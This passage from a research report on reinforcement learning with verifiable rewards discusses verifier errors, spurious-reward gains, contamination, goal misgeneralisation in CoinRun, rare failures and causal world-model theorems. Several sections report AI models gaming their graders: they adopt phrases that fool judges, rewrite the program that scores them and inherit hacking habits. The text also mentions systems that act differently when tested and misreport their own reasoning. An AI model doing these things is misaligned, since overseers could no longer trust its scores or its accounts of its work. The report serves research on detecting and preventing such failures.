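Suppose a verifier accepts a wrong answer with probability *f* and rejects a correct one with probability *m*, and nothing else affects its errors. If a model is correct with probability *q*, its expected reward is

*q*(1 − *m*) + (1 − *q*)*f* = *f* + (1 − *m* − *f*)*q*.

The first term on the right is the same whatever the model does, so the baseline removes it. That leaves the model's accuracy multiplied by 1 − *m* − *f*. If *f* is 0.1 and *m* is 0.2, the multiplier is 0.7, so training keeps 70% of the signal and still moves in the right direction. If the multiplier is zero, the reward carries no information about correctness, and if it is negative, training favours wrong answers.

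Much of the harm from this verifier's errors is that selection needs more data. In the earlier example, the useful step A raised success from 30% to 60%, and detecting that difference took 40 rollouts with the step and 40 without. With this verifier, the step raises the average reward from 31% to 52%, and detecting the difference takes about 80 of each.

More data can't fully repair the damage if the trainer penalises the model for moving away from its base model. With the penalty used earlier (β = 0.1), perfect training could multiply the odds of a correct answer against a wrong one by about 22,000. The gap in expected reward between correct and wrong answers is now 0.7 instead of 1, which cuts that factor to about 1,100. A correct answer that the base model writes once in a million attempts would then appear about 0.1% of the time instead of 2%.

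*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of verifier errors in RLVR and finds that random errors mostly slow learning. In one experiment, Lv and colleagues reversed the rewards on 40% of the questions, which multiplies the reward by 0.2 on average. Qwen2.5-7B still improved from 4.82% to 72.02% on MATH-500, a standard set of 500 competition problems. It reached 75.85% when every reward was correct.

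Other models tolerate much less noise. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when the researchers reversed the rewards on 30% of questions, although the formula, with a multiplier of 0.4, predicts only slower learning. The kind of error also matters. In a programming experiment with a multiplier of 0.3, the final score was 16.0 when most errors were wrongly rejected answers and 14.6 when most were wrongly accepted ones, compared with 20.8 with no errors. The formula gives the average direction of training, but it can't be used to predict how much noise a particular model can tolerate.

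### Errors that a model can learn to cause

Suppose a verifier judges every answer correctly, except that it accepts any answer containing a certain phrase. A model gets some hard problems right 20% of the time, and the phrase appears in 1% of its right answers and 1% of its wrong ones. The verifier accepts every right answer and only 1% of wrong ones, so the multiplier is 0.99, and someone who audited those answers would conclude that the verifier is excellent.

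But an answer with the phrase always earns the reward, and an answer without it earns the reward only 20% of the time, so the phrase has a task-advantage ratio of 5. If each new policy copies the mix of behaviour among the successful answers, and the model gets no better at the problems, the odds of the phrase rise fivefold in each round. After five rounds, the phrase appears in 97% of answers, and the verifier accepts 97% of the wrong ones. The verifier's code hasn't changed, but its error rate has risen because the model now uses the phrase in nearly every answer.

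Unlike an idle habit, this phrase earns its reward directly. Credit assignment has worked perfectly, on a faulty score.

Gupta and Joshi describe experiments in which Egashira and colleagues planted errors of this kind in a verifier for arithmetic puzzles. When the verifier accepted any answer containing the word "python", the model's true accuracy ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under a correct verifier. When it accepted any answer opening with "Certainly", accuracy levelled off at 64.3%. The model did not exploit a feature that the verifier wrongly accepted only half the time, because the advantage was too small. The damage depended on that advantage multiplied by how often the model used the feature at the start of training. A weak model that never uses such a feature may therefore be safe with a verifier that a stronger model would exploit.

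Some consistent grading errors give the model nothing to exploit. In one programming experiment, incomplete tests raised the training score by 8.37 points but changed accuracy on separate tests by only 0.20. The incomplete tests belonged to particular problems, and the share of the model's programs that were wrongly accepted didn't grow over 800 training steps. Wrong answer keys are worse if they contain mistakes that the model tends to make. Such keys reduced accuracy by between 1.5 and 9.8 points as their share rose from 10% to 100%.

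A model can also learn to avoid errors. When a checker rejected correct answers in English, one model learned to answer in Chinese.

### What real verifiers get wrong

Checkers that compare an answer with a key mostly err by rejecting correct answers. On average, they accept 86% to 93% of correct answers in mathematics, but only 35% to 58% in general science. These rates depend heavily on small settings. In an audit cited by Gupta and Joshi, four set-ups of widely used mathematics checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of answers that were mathematically identical to the key.

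Software tests tend to err the other way, by passing code that is wrong. A program built to look for weaknesses found a patch that was known to be wrong but passed the tests for 28.5% of the tasks sampled from SWE-bench Verified, a well-known programming benchmark.

Language models used as judges also tend to accept too many wrong answers. On MATH-500, one judge accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of correct ones, a multiplier of about 0.5. A rule-based checker accepted no wrong answers and rejected 10.4% of correct ones, a multiplier of about 0.9. Judges are easier to exploit too, because some accept a stock opening phrase or an almost empty answer.

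Even a flawless checker can enforce the wrong requirement. For example, a program that checks formal proofs can verify that a proof establishes a given formal statement, but not that the statement correctly translates the original problem.

### Gains from random rewards

If a trainer awards 1 or 0 by tossing a coin, *f* and *m* are both 0.5 and the multiplier is zero. Training should then cause only random drift. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, tried this on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model with seven billion weights that its developers had specialised for mathematics. They trained it with GRPO under several scoring rules for 300 steps, and its accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 49.4% by the following amounts:

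| An answer earned the reward if | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|
| It was correct | 29.1 |
| It matched the untrained model's most common answer | 27.1 |
| It matched a particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| A random draw came up 1 | 21.4 |
| It put any answer in the required box | 13.8 |

Models from two other families, Llama and OLMo, gained little from random rewards or got worse.

The researchers suggest that training made a useful existing behaviour more common. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python code in 65% of its answers, although it could not run the code and had to predict the output itself. It got 60.9% of those answers right, compared with 28.0% of the rest. During training with random rewards, the share of answers containing code eventually reached 95.6%.

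The model might write code mainly for easier problems, so that comparison alone doesn't show that code helps. To test whether it does, the researchers forced the untrained model to begin every answer with a statement that it would use Python, and its accuracy rose by 15 points. The same opening lowered the accuracy of Llama3.1-8B-Instruct by 21.6 points. A habit that helps one model can therefore hurt another, which may explain part of the difference between model families, but not how random rewards could strengthen the habit.

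### Is clipping responsible?

Shao and colleagues trace the effect to clipping, which limits how much GRPO can change a token's probability in one batch, typically to between 0.8 and 1.2 times the old value. Random rewards push the probability up as often as down. But once it passes the upper limit, clipping blocks further increases and still allows decreases, so on average the probability drifts back. Below the lower limit, the opposite happens.

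These two effects do not balance for common tokens. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a token with a probability of 85%. Its upper limit would be 102%, which a probability can never reach, so only the upward drift applies. Clipping can therefore make a model's usual choices even more likely, whether or not they are right.

When Shao and colleagues removed clipping in three different ways, random rewards no longer produced a reliable gain, although a few runs improved by chance. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, used the same model, training problems and main settings and found almost the reverse, with accuracy often rising without clipping and sometimes falling with it. They also found that clipping took effect for at most 0.2% of tokens, and calculated that the ordinary part of the update was at least 17 times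 as large as the correction from clipping.

The calculation is less decisive than it looks, because a small bias that always pushed the same way would add up over many updates, while the ordinary part of the update points in a random direction each time under random rewards and largely cancels out. The repeated runs are better evidence against clipping as the main cause. Chen and colleagues find that clipping makes the model's answers less varied, but that accuracy can rise or fall when this happens.

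### Had the model seen the test?

Wu and colleagues blame contamination, meaning that the test problems were already in the text the model first learned from. They gave models only the first 60% of each MATH-500 question. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest of the question word for word in 54.6% of cases and answered 53.6% of the incomplete questions correctly. For Llama3.1-8B, the figures were 3.8% and 2.4%. On LiveMathBench, a newer set of problems, the Qwen model completed none of the questions and answered 2% correctly.

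The researchers then generated new 5-step and 10-step arithmetic problems that no model could have seen. On these, rewarding correct answers led to steady improvement. Random rewards made training unstable and brought no reliable gain, and rewarding wrong answers quickly ruined the model's performance.

This is strong evidence that Qwen2.5-Math-7B had seen much of MATH-500, and weaker evidence that memory caused the whole gain. The arithmetic problems also differ from MATH-500 in that they are long calculations instead of questions in words, and the researchers gave partial credit for close answers. Shao and colleagues also report that the model stays accurate when someone changes the numbers in familiar problems, which it could not do by recalling stored answers. But it stops writing code when someone retells a problem as a different story, so it may have memorised methods for certain types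 of problem as well as some answers.

Yan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, looked for signs of recall inside the network. During training on wrong answers, the Qwen model became more confident of the MATH-500 answers but worse at predicting the full text of the problems and solutions. Llama and OLMo models became less confident of the answers and also worse at predicting the text. Copying internal activity from the trained Qwen model into the untrained one restored much of the lost accuracy at layers up to about 18 to 20, but much less from layer 21 onwards. The researchers could also raise or lower the score on contaminated tests by strengthening or weakening particular units.

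They assumed, however, that the model had memorised the answer to any question it got wrong before training and right afterwards. For some of those questions, the model could instead have begun to use a better method. The experiment gives stronger evidence of where the network changed than that the change is recall.

### Do strong models gain from noise?

The third explanation is that random rewards help models that are already good at the task. Chen and colleagues found a similar gain in a Llama model that had learned from DeepSeek-R1's solutions. In a run without clipping, its accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 65.6% to 76.6% within 100 steps, before training became unstable and performance fell sharply. A smaller Qwen model with 1.5 billion weights gained much less. When Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained on harder AIME problems, its accuracy fluctuated and improved little.

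These results show that contamination isn't enough to produce a large gain, because the smaller Qwen model had probably seen the test too. They leave open whether a gain is possible without contamination, because the Llama model's base and teacher were both contaminated on MATH-500, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge.

Their mathematical account also doesn't explain the gain. If *c* of a group's *G* answers are correct, accurate rewards would give those answers a total advantage of *c*(*G* − *c*)/*G*. By their calculation, random rewards destroy exactly this amount on average, so nothing remains. With 16 answers, the loss is 4 when eight are correct and 1.75 when 14 are. A strong model therefore loses less and trains more smoothly, but only because it had less to gain. A weak model with just two correct answers also loses 1.75.

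Contamination probably explains much of the gain on MATH-500, since it explains why the effect nearly disappears on new problems. It doesn't explain which part of training brings out the memorized material. Strength and contamination are also hard to separate, because a model trained on many of the test problems will look strong on that test. Researchers could separate them by pretraining two copies of a model on text that differs only in whether it includes the test. Gupta and Joshi likewise treat the cause as an open question.

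### Reading a score gain as learned skill

Random rewards produced about three-quarters as large a gain as correct ones, but the two runs probably improved in different ways, so the 7.7-point difference isn't a reliable measure of how much skill the model learned from correct rewards. With correct rewards, the model at first wrote more code and later less, as it became better at solving problems in words. On the 2025 AIME, which was newer than all the models tested, correct rewards had a clear advantage, and the other rewards changed accuracy by between −0.4 and 4.5 points.

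The starting score can also be misleading. Wu and colleagues found that the untrained Qwen model did much better without the standard conversation format, and that much of its apparent gain from training came from adapting to that format. According to *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, a follow-up post by the team that ran the random-reward experiments, adding irrelevant text to the prompt improved the untrained model's MATH-500 result by 19.4%. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that a model claimed to reason better should at least beat a well-prompted base model, which needs no further training.

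In the February 2026 version of their paper, Shao and colleagues warn that large gains in Qwen models may not reflect improved ability. This affects much of the research, since 44 of the 46 training studies in Gupta and Joshi's review use a Qwen model. In the opening example, a Qwen3 model nearly doubled its accuracy on AIME problems. Some of that gain might also be recall, because Wu and colleagues found similar signs of memorisation in Qwen3. The experiments with invented string functions and grammars are much less open to this objection, because their tasks did not exist when the models first learned from text.

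A rising score is better evidence of a new skill if the problems are newer than the model and neither random rewards nor a better prompt produces the same rise.

### When training succeeds at the wrong task

A random reward gives training no consistent direction. In reward hacking, training does improve the model, but at something its designers did not want. This can happen even when every premise of the argument holds except the one about the reward signal.

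Gupta and Joshi describe several cases:

- With a judge that approved certain stock openings, 94.26% of one model's outputs turned into a single opening phrase.
- With another judge, training collapsed in 5 of 10 runs on mathematics problems, usually because the model had learned to write nothing. This took about 170 steps.
- A checker for logic puzzles tested only whether a model labelled the examples correctly, when the task was to find the rule behind them. The model's score and its true performance began to separate at about step 250, as it learned to list labels instead of looking for a rule.

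In each case the training score would have looked good. These cases are also mostly single tricks that became common, rather than accumulation in the sense used here. The closest example of accumulation is a model that could alter the program that evaluated it. It failed at this early on and largely stopped trying, but later it succeeded. By the end it did this in 99.9% of attempts and solved only 1.2% of the programming problems. Such hacking succeeded most readily when the model earned little reward by honest means. But nobody has shown which of the model's later steps depended on earlier ones.

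Models can also inherit a tendency to hack from another model. Khalifa and colleagues trained six models on another model's solutions, only 1.2% of which contained hacking. Two of the six, both Qwen models, began to hack within 100 steps of RLVR, and their true performance collapsed. Two of eight models that skipped the training on solutions also learned to hack, but their true performance levelled off instead of collapsing. These samples are too small to compare the rates of hacking reliably.

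More capable models can find more ways to hack, and longer training gives them more chances. But hacking isn't universal. When researchers planted eight biases in a judge, models exploited six of them after 68 to 478 steps and never exploited the other two. Among 13 leading models tested on tool-use tasks, the share of attempts that exploited the automatic grader ranged from zero to 22.3%.

### Better verifiers and separate checks

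If a trainer knows *f* and *m*, replacing the reward *R* with

(*R* − *f*) / (1 − *m* − *f*)

corrects for random errors. With *f* = 0.1 and *m* = 0.2, an accepted answer then counts as 1.29 and a rejected one as −0.14, so a correct answer averages exactly 1 and a wrong one exactly 0. This restores the size of the signal but enlarges the noise with it. It also assumes that the error rates stay fixed. In the example with the accepted phrase, *f* was 1% at the start and 97% after five rounds. Gupta and Joshi found no test of such corrections against an error that a model can exploit.

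The more obvious remedy is a better verifier. In one experiment, asking a small model to review only the answers that a rule-based checker rejected added 2.6 to 2.8 points of accuracy. But a verifier that was far more accurate than a standard checker on fixed examples added only 0.8 points when researchers trained with it. Retraining a judge on the phrases that had fooled it prevented all eight collapses seen earlier, although a new search found phrases that still fooled it in 8.75% to 31% of cases. Repairs can also introduce errors, as when language models rewrote weak software tests and 61.9% of the new tests rejected the correct solution.

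A developer can also keep a more trusted check out of training and compare its score with the training score. If only the training score rises, something is wrong. This works only if the trusted check doesn't miss the same errors as the training measure. Nine leading models used as judges made such similar mistakes that together they were worth about two independent votes. A check also stops being independent once training optimises against it.

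Using the trusted check for only part of the training is of limited help. In the experiments by Egashira and colleagues, a model trained with a perfect verifier at every tenth step improved late instead of plateauing permanently. Preventing collapse took a perfect verifier at every second step, and even then the model kept producing the phrase that fooled the faulty verifier.

### A slow test above a fast one

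*Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning*, by Gwern, proposes a more general arrangement. A fast inner process learns from a convenient measure that may be wrong, and a slow outer process tests the results against something that can't be faked. For example, a company can manage its staff by any internal targets it likes, but if the targets don't lead to profit, it eventually goes bankrupt. Bankruptcy gives very little information about which decisions were bad, because it is a single yes-or-no outcome for millions of them, but it can still remove a company whose targets have gone wrong.

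DeepMind trained agents to play a capture-the-flag video game in this way. Within each match, an agent learned from frequent feedback, in the form of points for events such as capturing a flag. An agent that learned only from points might collect many of them and still lose the match. So an outer process compared 30 agents by whether they won and replaced the weaker ones with altered copies of the better ones. It also corrected what the feedback rewarded by changing how much each agent valued the different events.

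The outer process needs many candidates, accurate copying and enough trials. Estimating the win rates of 30 agents to within five percentage points, with 95% confidence, takes about 1,400 matches per agent, by the formula for choosing the best of a fixed set. That is easy in a simulated game and impossible when each trial takes a year. Gwern makes a similar point about companies, which can't copy themselves accurately, and about cultures, which change quickly and rarely die out. He therefore thinks traditional practices contain much less hidden wisdom than their defenders claim, especially in medicine, where feedback is slow and unclear. Farming is a partial exception, because harvests give regular, important feedback.

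The outer test also has to measure what people want. Winning is the whole purpose of a game, so a match result can't be wrong in the way a judge's opinion can. A carefully checked answer to a mathematics problem is almost as reliable. For a model that gives medical or business advice, the true outcome may take years to appear and may have many causes besides the advice. A developer who uses users' ratings instead is using one fast, fallible measure to check another.

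## Conditions that training never tested

Even a perfect verifier scores only what happens in training. Premise 6, transfer, requires the conditions of use to resemble those of training in the ways that matter, and an outcome reward contains no information about which ways matter.

### The coin at the end of the level

In the best-known failure of transfer, mentioned earlier, a game-playing system ran to the right instead of collecting a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues used CoinRun, a game in which the player starts at the left of a level, avoids enemies and obstacles, and scores only by reaching a coin, which is worth 10 points. They trained agents with PPO for 200 million time steps on 100,000 levels, all of which had the coin at the right-hand end.

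When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the agent crossed the levels competently but generally ignored the coin and carried on to the end. They call this goal misgeneralisation, which means that a system keeps its skills in new conditions but uses them for a different goal from the one that training rewarded. The score was correct, unlike in reward hacking. Running past the coin earns nothing, so training would have discouraged it if the coin had ever been anywhere else.

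An agent that ignores the coin can still collect it often, because the coin may lie in its path. *CoinRun* (Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues, 2023) reports a repeat of the experiment in which the trained agent reached the coin in 59.13% of 50,000 test levels. A policy that only moved or jumped to the right reached it in 55.50%. The paper promotes a company's proprietary remedy, but this comparison doesn't depend on it.

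Langosco and colleagues also tested what the agent had learned instead. When they made the wall at the end of the level permeable, the agent ran straight through it in all 114 cases, so it was moving right rather than towards the wall. But the second network, which PPO uses to predict rewards, predicted the highest rewards just before the wall, and the presence of a coin had no discernible effect on its predictions. The two networks had therefore learned different substitutes for the coin.

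The reward doesn't determine which substitute a system learns. In another experiment, an agent learned to find a yellow line in a maze and was then offered a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time, although colour and shape had predicted the reward equally well. A substitute can also be a useful step towards the real goal. One agent earned rewards only for opening chests, but needed keys to open them, and keys were scarce in training. When keys were plentiful, it collected all of them before opening the last chests, though it needed only half.

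A few counterexamples can be enough to prevent the problem, but the share needed in one task is a poor guide to the share needed in another. Placing the coin randomly in just 2% of the CoinRun training levels greatly improved the agent's behaviour. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), agents trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the level later found them anywhere. But in a maze where the cheese was near one corner during training, the agent kept using the corner as a guide until the cheese could appear across quite a large area. In Yang and colleagues' tool experiment, the misleading cue still had a clear effect when a fifth of the prompts that contained it were counterexamples.

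Another remedy is to train for the smallest worst-case regret instead of the best average score. Regret is the gap between a policy's score and the best possible score in a given situation. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) tests this method on game-playing agents. The method gives great weight to levels where the coin is in the middle, even if they are rare, but training still has to be able to produce them.

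### Evidence from language-model agents

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* still uses the coin experiment to illustrate goal misgeneralisation. There is less evidence from language models. *Institutional AI* (2026) describes a test in which Gopher, an older DeepMind model, had to evaluate arithmetic expressions and ask for any missing values. When no values were missing, it asked a redundant question.

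Yang and colleagues' experiment with misleading cues is more like CoinRun. However, their model still answered most of the mathematics problems correctly, so although it had learned a wrong habit, it had not clearly learned a wrong goal.

Longer tasks could make such errors more serious. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), a survey, says that a small difference between the intended objective and the learned one can affect many later actions before anyone detects it. Scoring each step with process rewards may not help, because every step can look reasonable while the whole sequence serves the wrong goal. The survey notes that the evidence for process rewards comes mainly from mathematics and doesn't show that they detect such failures.

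*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) gives a formal result that applies beyond games. If the training conditions fit two substantially different goals equally well, training may produce an agent that competently pursues the wrong one in other conditions. The result doesn't establish how likely this is. Language models have an advantage over the CoinRun agents because their training text contains a great deal about what people usually want, which may make the intended goal easier to learn than an odd substitute. How much of that advantage remains after long outcome training is an empirical question.

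### Failures that are rare

Even if the conditions of use match those of training exactly, a failure may be too rare to appear in tests. If it happens with probability *p* in each trial, the chance of *n* independent trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this equal to 5% gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three. After 10,000 trials without a failure, a tester can say with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below about 3 in 10,000. If people then used the system 10 million times a day, that rate would produce 3,000 failures a day. Lowering the limit to one in a million would take about three million trials without a failure.

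The trials also have to be independent. Suppose a tester runs a model 100 times on each of 100 problems, and the model always fails on certain kinds of problem and never on others. The 10,000 runs then count as only 100 trials, and the limit rises to 3%. Even small failure rates add up over long tasks. An agent that fails on 3 in 10,000 steps would fail at least once in 26% of tasks with 1,000 steps.

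Outcome training does little to correct rare failures. The AIME training run described at the start of the report produced about 471,000 attempts. A mistake that occurred once in 10,000 attempts would have appeared about 47 times and lowered the average score by a hundredth of a percentage point. Picking the best of many candidates by average score has the same weakness.

### Harm that comes late or can't be undone

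Some harm is common but appears too late to affect the score, like the slow poisoning from badly prepared manioc. Suppose a developer trains a tutoring model on whether students get their next exercise right. Giving strong hints raises that score at once. If the same students are worse at working alone a year later, the model will already have been in use for a long time, and the developer may have built later models that also give strong hints. Recording the later result would help, but teaching, illness and other software would also have affected it during the year, so measuring the hints' effect would take many students and a good comparison group.

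Irreversible harm is a separate problem, because it can be immediate and obvious. Suppose a programming agent deletes a company's only copy of its customer records. In a training sandbox, this is one failed rollout, with the same zero reward as a misplaced bracket. The designers can set a much larger penalty, but only for disasters they have thought of. In real use, noticing the mistake doesn't restore the records. Selection works by discarding failures and trying again, so it depends on failures being tolerable.

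A long record of success can be especially misleading when a serious enough failure would have ended the record. Anyone who looks back on it will see no such failure, whether the system was safe or lucky.

### When iterative design fails

The alignment researcher John Wentworth builds a broader argument on such gaps in his 2022 essay *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails*. Engineers normally try a design, see what goes wrong and fix it. If that process is enough to make advanced AI safe, he argues, people will probably survive it. He concludes that the process fails in most scenarios where AI kills everyone, so people who want to reduce the risk should concentrate on those failures.

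He describes several ways in which it can fail:

- Training hides the problem. A software executive pays developers to reduce the number of error messages on a dashboard, and they write programs that fail silently. Wentworth thinks training on human ratings is similar, because it removes the faults that raters notice and keeps the ones they overlook.
- Nobody asks the right question. An AI designs a cheap fusion generator that works perfectly, and nobody asks whether it could easily become a bomb. An AI adviser could raise the question, but people may lack the knowledge to check its answer.
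- The harm takes too long. Leaded petrol made engines run more smoothly, and no short laboratory test would have revealed the damage it did over decades of widespread use.
- The goal is hard to measure. Wentworth quotes an example from Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher. Trial and error can show which messages persuade Bob to vote for Alice, but not whether voting for her would help create the society he wants.

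He also mentions a sudden jump in capability, which would leave no time for corrections, and a system that behaves well in tests to deceive its developers.

The argument shows where to look for the danger, but not how likely it is. The resulting research advice also depends on other people doing the ordinary testing and fixing, which may not happen. A system may have to work the first time it controls something important, but developers can still get a lot of useful feedback beforehand from weaker systems and safer settings.

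Two ways of extending the feedback are staged deployment, in which a developer releases a system to a few users before everyone else, and simulation. Each helps with some gaps more than others:

| Gap | Staged deployment | Simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Changed conditions | Reveals problems that early users run into | Covers conditions that designers vary |
| Rare failures | Adds many real trials | Can make rare situations common |
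| Delayed harm | Helps if each stage lasts long enough | Helps if designers can model the cause |
| Irreversible harm | Limits how many people it affects | Removes the real cost of a failure |

A 1925 engine simulation would have shown leaded petrol working well unless its designers had included lead's effect on the brain. Designers don't need to foresee every detail, since they can vary many features at random. The CoinRun agents that trained with coins in a fifth of the level, for example, coped with the rest. But designers have to include the relevant feature somehow. Neither method is reliable if a system can recognise a test and behaves differently outside it.

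*Worlds Where Iterative Design Succeeds?*, a response from October 2025, asks whether developers could start with a fairly powerful AI that accepts correction in familiar conditions and carefully improve it until it accepts correction everywhere. Its author takes the possibility seriously but calls the discussion unsatisfying. He or she still thinks that trying to build a superintelligence that accepts correction would be reckless and would probably fail.

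### Can selection teach a learner about causes?

A learner that knew enough about causes could handle conditions that nobody had tested. A thermostat has no such knowledge, so if someone connects its output to an air conditioner instead of a heater, it will keep cooling a room that is already too cold. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves that an agent that copes with enough changes of this kind must have learned how the relevant parts of its environment affect one another.

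Their theorem concerns interventions, which are outside changes to the environment, such as fixing a variable at a chosen value. The agent learns which intervention has happened and chooses a policy. If its regret is low under every intervention in a large set, its choices contain enough information to reconstruct an approximate causal model, including which variables affect which and how strongly. For small regrets, the model's error grows in proportion to the regret, and at zero regret the model is exact. An approximate model may omit weak causal links.

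The proof works by finding the points at which the agent's choice changes. In an example adapted from *Math for AI safety* (2026), treatment A cures anyone with a certain infection and treatment B cures anyone with a certain gene. The agent can't see who has either, and scores a point for each cure. A researcher sets the infection rate to different values and records which treatment the agent chooses. If it switches from B to A when the infection rate passes 70%, its behaviour implies that 70% of patients have the gene. An agent with zero regret must switch when the infection rate passes the true share of patients with the gene. Repeating this with different mixtures of interventions reveals the other probabilities, one at a time.

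Richens and Everitt also prove the converse, that an approximate causal model is enough to find policies with low regret. The assumptions are demanding, however:

- The agent has to do well under interventions on every variable in the environment, and also when some of its own observations are missing.
- Its decision affects the score directly and doesn't change the environment first. This excludes most tasks that take several actions, though Richens and Everitt expect the result to extend to them.
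- The best decision depends on the state of the environment, and the probabilities don't happen to cancel out exactly.
- The researcher knows what the agent is scored on and can ask it about as many interventions as necessary. *Math for AI safety* lists a version with a limited number of experiments as an open problem.

The paper discusses the result under the heading "No competence without understanding", which is too strong if competence means a high score in one set of conditions. Thompson's circuit could tell two tones apart without a causal model of anything. Richens and Everitt say more carefully that *robust* control requires such a model. A system without one must therefore do badly after some change, as the CoinRun agent did when the coin moved, although CoinRun does not meet the result's assumption about decisions.

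The theorem also doesn't show that outcome training will produce the necessary knowledge. Richens and Everitt acknowledge that an agent can't learn a causal model if its training data fit several models equally well. Randomly chosen actions, like those used in the REINFORCE update, reveal the effects of the agent's own choices, but not necessarily how other parts of the world affect one another.

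Learning from records of past actions is even harder. *When Do Causal World Models Help Modular LLM Agents* (2026) points out that a hidden factor can influence both the action and the result, as with the patients who chose whether to take a drug. A model can then predict results accurately from the records and still be wrong about what the action causes.

### World models in general agents

A related theorem concerns agents that pursue many goals in an unchanging environment. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, consider goals that consist of up to *n* steps in sequence, such as reaching one place and then another. For every such goal, the agent's chance of success has to be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. Its policy then determines the probability *P* that a given action in a given situation leads to a given result, with an error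 of at most

√(2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ))).

The proof offers the agent a choice between two incompatible goals. For example, suppose pressing a button sometimes turns on a light. The agent can commit to the light coming on more than 60 times in 100 presses, or to it coming on 60 times or fewer. Its choice shows which outcome it treats as more likely, and repeating the choice with numbers other than 60 narrows down the probability that a press turns on the light.

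If *P* is 50% and the agent can handle goals of 101 steps with δ = 0.1, the error is at most 7.5 percentage points. If the agent can handle 1,001 steps but succeeds only a tenth as often as possible, the error is at most 7.1 points. Long-term competence therefore requires accurate information about the world, even when the agent often fails. But a competent agent may know very little about rare events. If an agent performs perfectly on goals of 1,001 steps and an event happens 3 times in 10,000, the permitted error is about 8 in 10,000, so the agent could treat the event as impossible.

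Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of the method in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. Every agent they trained failed completely on some goals, which breaks the theorem's assumption, but the method still recovered the probabilities with a low average error.

The theorem assumes that the agent sees the whole state of its environment, though *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the idea to agents that don't. The theorem also doesn't cover agents that pursue only immediate results. Richens and colleagues prove that such an agent can be optimal without its policy revealing anything about the probabilities.

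The theorem also guarantees very little for a language model that only writes answers, because the only environment it has to predict is its own text. A model that uses tools or deals with people has more to predict, but it rarely observes the whole situation.

Predicting what happens next also requires less than full causal knowledge. If two readings on a machine always change together, an agent can predict both after every action without knowing whether one drives the other. It needs to know this only if someone interferes with one of them. Richens and colleagues conclude that adapting to new environments requires strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals in the same environment.

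Both theorems concern information in the agent's behaviour. *Math for AI safety* stresses that the causal result doesn't show whether or how the agent represents the model internally. Either an enormous table of correct responses or a network that reasoned about causes would satisfy the theorems. The reconstructed model also depends on which variables a researcher asks about, and the network may use different ones.

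### What researchers find inside networks

Only examining a network's internals can show whether it contains something like a model and uses it. Richens and Everitt discuss a language model that researchers trained to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. Its training data contained lists of moves but no pictures of the board. The researchers nevertheless found a representation of the board in its internal activity, and when they changed that representation, the predicted moves changed to match. This worked even for board positions absent from the training data. In Dalton's study of addition, the network also represented the carry digits, but changing them rarely had the predicted effect.

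The clearest case of a recovered mechanism comes from a small network that Neel Nanda and colleagues trained on addition that wraps around at 113, as hours wrap around on a clock. They reported in 2023 that the network had learned a method based on trigonometry. It represents a number *a* as the angle *wa*, where *w* is a whole number of turns divided by 113, so that adding 113 leads back to the same point on the circle. It then combines the two inputs using identities such as

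cos(*wa* + *wb*) = cos *wa* cos *wb* − sin *wa* sin *wb*.

The network scores each possible answer *c* based on cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)), which is highest when *c* is the correct total. Using several values of *w* makes the correct answer stand out. Nobody gave the network this method. Training only corrected its answers, and the method accumulated in the weights because it produced the right ones.

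*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (2025) warns against expecting such order in general. It proposes that ordinary training tends to produce "fractured, entangled" representations, which can be good enough to solve a task without being ideal. A representation is fractured when it holds what should be one piece of knowledge in several separate pieces, and entangled when behaviours that should be independent influence one another. For example, a network might get every test question right even though it had learned to count coins and apples separately, and a change to its coin-counting would also affect how it named colours.

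If the hypothesis is correct, retention could suffer as well as transfer, because improving one skill could damage an unrelated one, and correcting a mistake in one place could leave it in another. However, the hypothesis generalises from observations that began with small evolved networks, and the modular-addition network is a single small network with one exact rule to learn. Language models may well contain both kinds of structure. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that larger language models also add with trigonometry, which suggests that orderly methods aren't limited to toy networks.

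Understanding a network's mechanism can also replace some testing. Someone who understands the modular-addition network can predict, without running it, that it will fail if the numbers wrap around at 114 instead of 113. They could not infer this from a perfect score on every pair of numbers up to 113.

### Which kind of understanding is missing?

These results concern different senses of "not understood":

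| Result | What it concerns | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| CoinRun | The learner's model of causes, and the designers' knowledge of the mechanism | Both can be poor when training scores are excellent |
| Causal-model theorem | The learner's model of causes | Coping with enough changes requires causal information |
| World-model theorem | The learner's model of causes | Pursuing long goals requires accurate predictions, but less causal knowledge |
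| Othello | The learner's model, and the designers' knowledge of the mechanism | A network can form and use a model that nobody gave it |
| Modular addition | The designers' knowledge of the mechanism | Researchers can sometimes recover it after training |
| Fractured representations | The designers' knowledge of the mechanism | Recovery may be much harder in many networks |

The theorems could also help designers find out why a behaviour works in the world. Richens and Everitt hope that people will be able to extract causal models from capable agents and learn from those models. They contrast this with AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins accurately but, according to a study they cite, has not improved understanding of how proteins fold. Their proof shows that extraction is possible in principle, but it assumes agents far more robust than any present system has been shown to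 be.

None of these results concerns the reasons a system gives for its behaviour. An agent could have an accurate causal model, use it in every decision and still describe its reasoning wrongly, as Claude did when explaining how it added 36 and 59.
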